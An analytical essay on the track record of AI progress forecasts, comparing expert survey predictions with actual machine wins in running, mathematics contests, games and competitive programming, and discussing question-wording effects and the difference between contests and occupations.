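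The survey's forecast for running was probably about two years too late. At its average speed in the Beijing half-marathon, Lightning would cover five kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has ever run the distance. The forecast for the Putnam, a yearly contest for North American undergraduates, was far too late. By the end of 2025, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student.

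Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, looked like the easiest of the seven, but people kept their lead well past the forecast date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares the 2016 answers with those from a 2019 survey. Under one method of combining the answers, the expected date moved from mid-2019 to late 2021, so after three years the win still seemed about two years away. This doesn't quite prove the 2016 forecast wrong, because the question was what a well-resourced laboratory could do if it chose to. People may have kept their lead because no such laboratory was interested enough to try, which a survey about feasibility can't predict.

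Levermore (2023) scored the survey's forecasts for all 32 milestones. Levermore judged that ten had happened by February 2023; the researchers had expected about nine. The forecasts had a *Brier score* of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

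The researchers' forecasts scored about 0.21. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31 per cent chance, would have scored about the same, so Levermore's conclusion that the researchers did fairly well seems generous. Randomly swapping their forecasts between milestones worsened the score to 0.31, so they did know something about the order. Levermore also rounded most of their probabilities down, which made the researchers look less accurate than they were.

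People predicted the timing of game milestones poorly. According to the median answers that Levermore used, four should have been feasible by the time of Levermore's assessment: poker, StarCraft, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Levermore counted only poker as reached. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in games and robotics. Three years later, the running robots had caught up with the forecasts.

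### How the wording changed the answers

Some of these dates depend heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but they often didn't. The first group's median estimate was ten years until AI had a 50 per cent chance of being able to write a top-40 pop song, while the second group put the chance within ten years at 27.5 per cent.

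For Go with limited practice, the first group's median was 8.5 years, which points to the end of 2024. The estimate that combined both groups was 17.6 years, or early 2034. Part of this nine-year gap comes from different averaging methods, but someone using the survey could still have defended either date for the end of the human lead.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report even larger effects in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Answers to the first kind of question gave an even chance within 17 years, and answers to the second kind gave an even chance within 34. The combined forecast was 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the combined forecast was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close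 together, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart.

The expected dates for the milestones changed between surveys, even though the descriptions hardly did. Of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues could compare, 15 had later expected dates than in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, though, the dates for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier.

This variation is a reason to distrust any single date, but it matters less for the order of milestones. In answers to both kinds of question, poker and StarCraft came well before running, and running came before the Putnam. Even that order proved unreliable, since machines could match the best Putnam students before they could outrun people.

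### Forecasts about competitive programming

After narrowly beating OpenAI's model in the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, Przemysław Dębiak wrote, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". A news report, *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025), suggested that beating such a model might soon become impossible. Both were right within a year, but neither had said how soon the human lead would end.

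They also gave little idea of how one-sided the 2026 final would be. AtCoder had prepared a "Humanity Prevails Award", but Understanding AI reports that the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

Experts who did give numbers were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a benchmark's hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent of the problems from one three-month period. Scores on later problems could be lower, but the institute thinks the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

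Forecasts for the next year may be more accurate. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue growth. Someone forecasting a year ahead can already see most of the machines and budgets, while someone forecasting 2030 has to guess at methods that nobody has invented yet.

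Understanding AI now predicts that the 2026 final was probably the last in which people had a realistic chance of beating the top models. Unlike "for now", this prediction will be easy to test if OpenAI or a competitor enters the next final.

### Signs that a lead is about to end

A narrow defeat is the most obvious sign that a machine will soon win, but it isn't a reliable one. Machines lost narrowly in the 1996 chess match, the 2018 Dota 2 games and the 2025 programming final, and won within 15 months. But Chess 4.7 scored almost as well against Levy as Deep Blue did in its 1996 match, and Levy stayed ahead of machines for another 11 years. Arimaa programs did no better in 2014, a year before the human lead ended, than in 2009, when it had six years left. A human lead can also end soon after a wide win. The winning robot in the 2025 half-marathon took more than two and a half times as long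 as the winning man, but robots were ahead a year later.

Measured returns to compute are a better guide to how much a machine must improve than to when it will. Deep Blue's designers came close in estimating the speed they needed, but their date was five years too early, mostly because building the machine took much longer than they expected. Predicting a date therefore also requires knowing the team's budget and schedule. In Go, the steady gain of a stone a year was more useful for predicting a date because it already reflected how fast people bought computers and improved their programs.

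Easily generated data also helps machines overtake people, especially when a computer can both run the contest and score it. Chess, Dota 2 and programming meet this condition, but debating doesn't, because people have to judge the speeches. Such data isn't enough on its own, since people led for years at Angry Birds and Arimaa, which a computer can also run.

A funded team working on the problem is probably the most useful sign that a machine will soon win, because it distinguishes the contests in which machines caught up quickly from Angry Birds and Arimaa. Companies prefer to fund contests they expect to win, so funding is not entirely independent evidence, but this hardly matters to an outsider trying to guess the result. A company that announces a rematch has usually seen its machine's private results, so the announcement is informative. The absence of a team suggests that people will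 stay ahead for now, but it mainly reflects a lack of interest and doesn't show how hard their lead would be to overcome.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers thought that five inputs had all contributed substantially to progress over the previous decade: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. When asked to imagine that only half as much of each had been available, they thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most.

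The signs are more convincing together. When a funded team narrowly lost a contest that a computer could run and score, and played a rematch, its program won within two years in chess, poker, Dota 2 and programming. The rule has to include the rematch because in StarCraft, DeepMind stopped before playing the best humans. Four cases are very few, and choosing the signs after seeing the results makes them look more reliable than they are. A fairer test would apply them to leads that people still hold. Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, won four of its ten matches against professional men in early 2026, and Sony is still improving it, so the signs suggest that the men's lead won't last long. However, practice on a real robot is expensive, and the men have barely begun to study how Ace plays.

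### Contests and occupations

Even an accurate forecast of when a machine will win a contest is little help in predicting when machines could take over the related occupation. The AtCoder finals give each entrant a precise problem and score the answers automatically. A working programmer may first have to find out what a customer wants, then fit the new code into an old system and fix faults that appear later. The 2026 result is strong evidence about how well machines solve contest problems, but much weaker evidence about how well they could do a programmer's job. In its report on OpenAI's overwhelming win, Understanding AI wrote that human programmers weren't obsolete, "at least not yet".

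An occupation also combines many tasks, and the hardest one can delay full automation. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks and machines have a 90 per cent chance of mastering each by a certain date. If the chances are independent, machines have only a 12 per cent chance of mastering all 20 by then. In practice, a method that works for one task often helps with others, so the true figure would be higher. But a machine that wins a contest may have mastered only one of the 20 tasks.

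The surveys also differ from most contests, where cost doesn't affect the result. They count an occupation as automatable only when machines can do it both better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI hasn't said what its 2026 victory cost, which a company would need to know when choosing between a programmer and a machine.

Contest results can seem to conflict with forecasts about occupations. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Three years later, OpenAI's system beat some of the world's best programmers at both kinds of AtCoder problem. Those 91 people may have been thinking of their own profession, and they could still be right about it.
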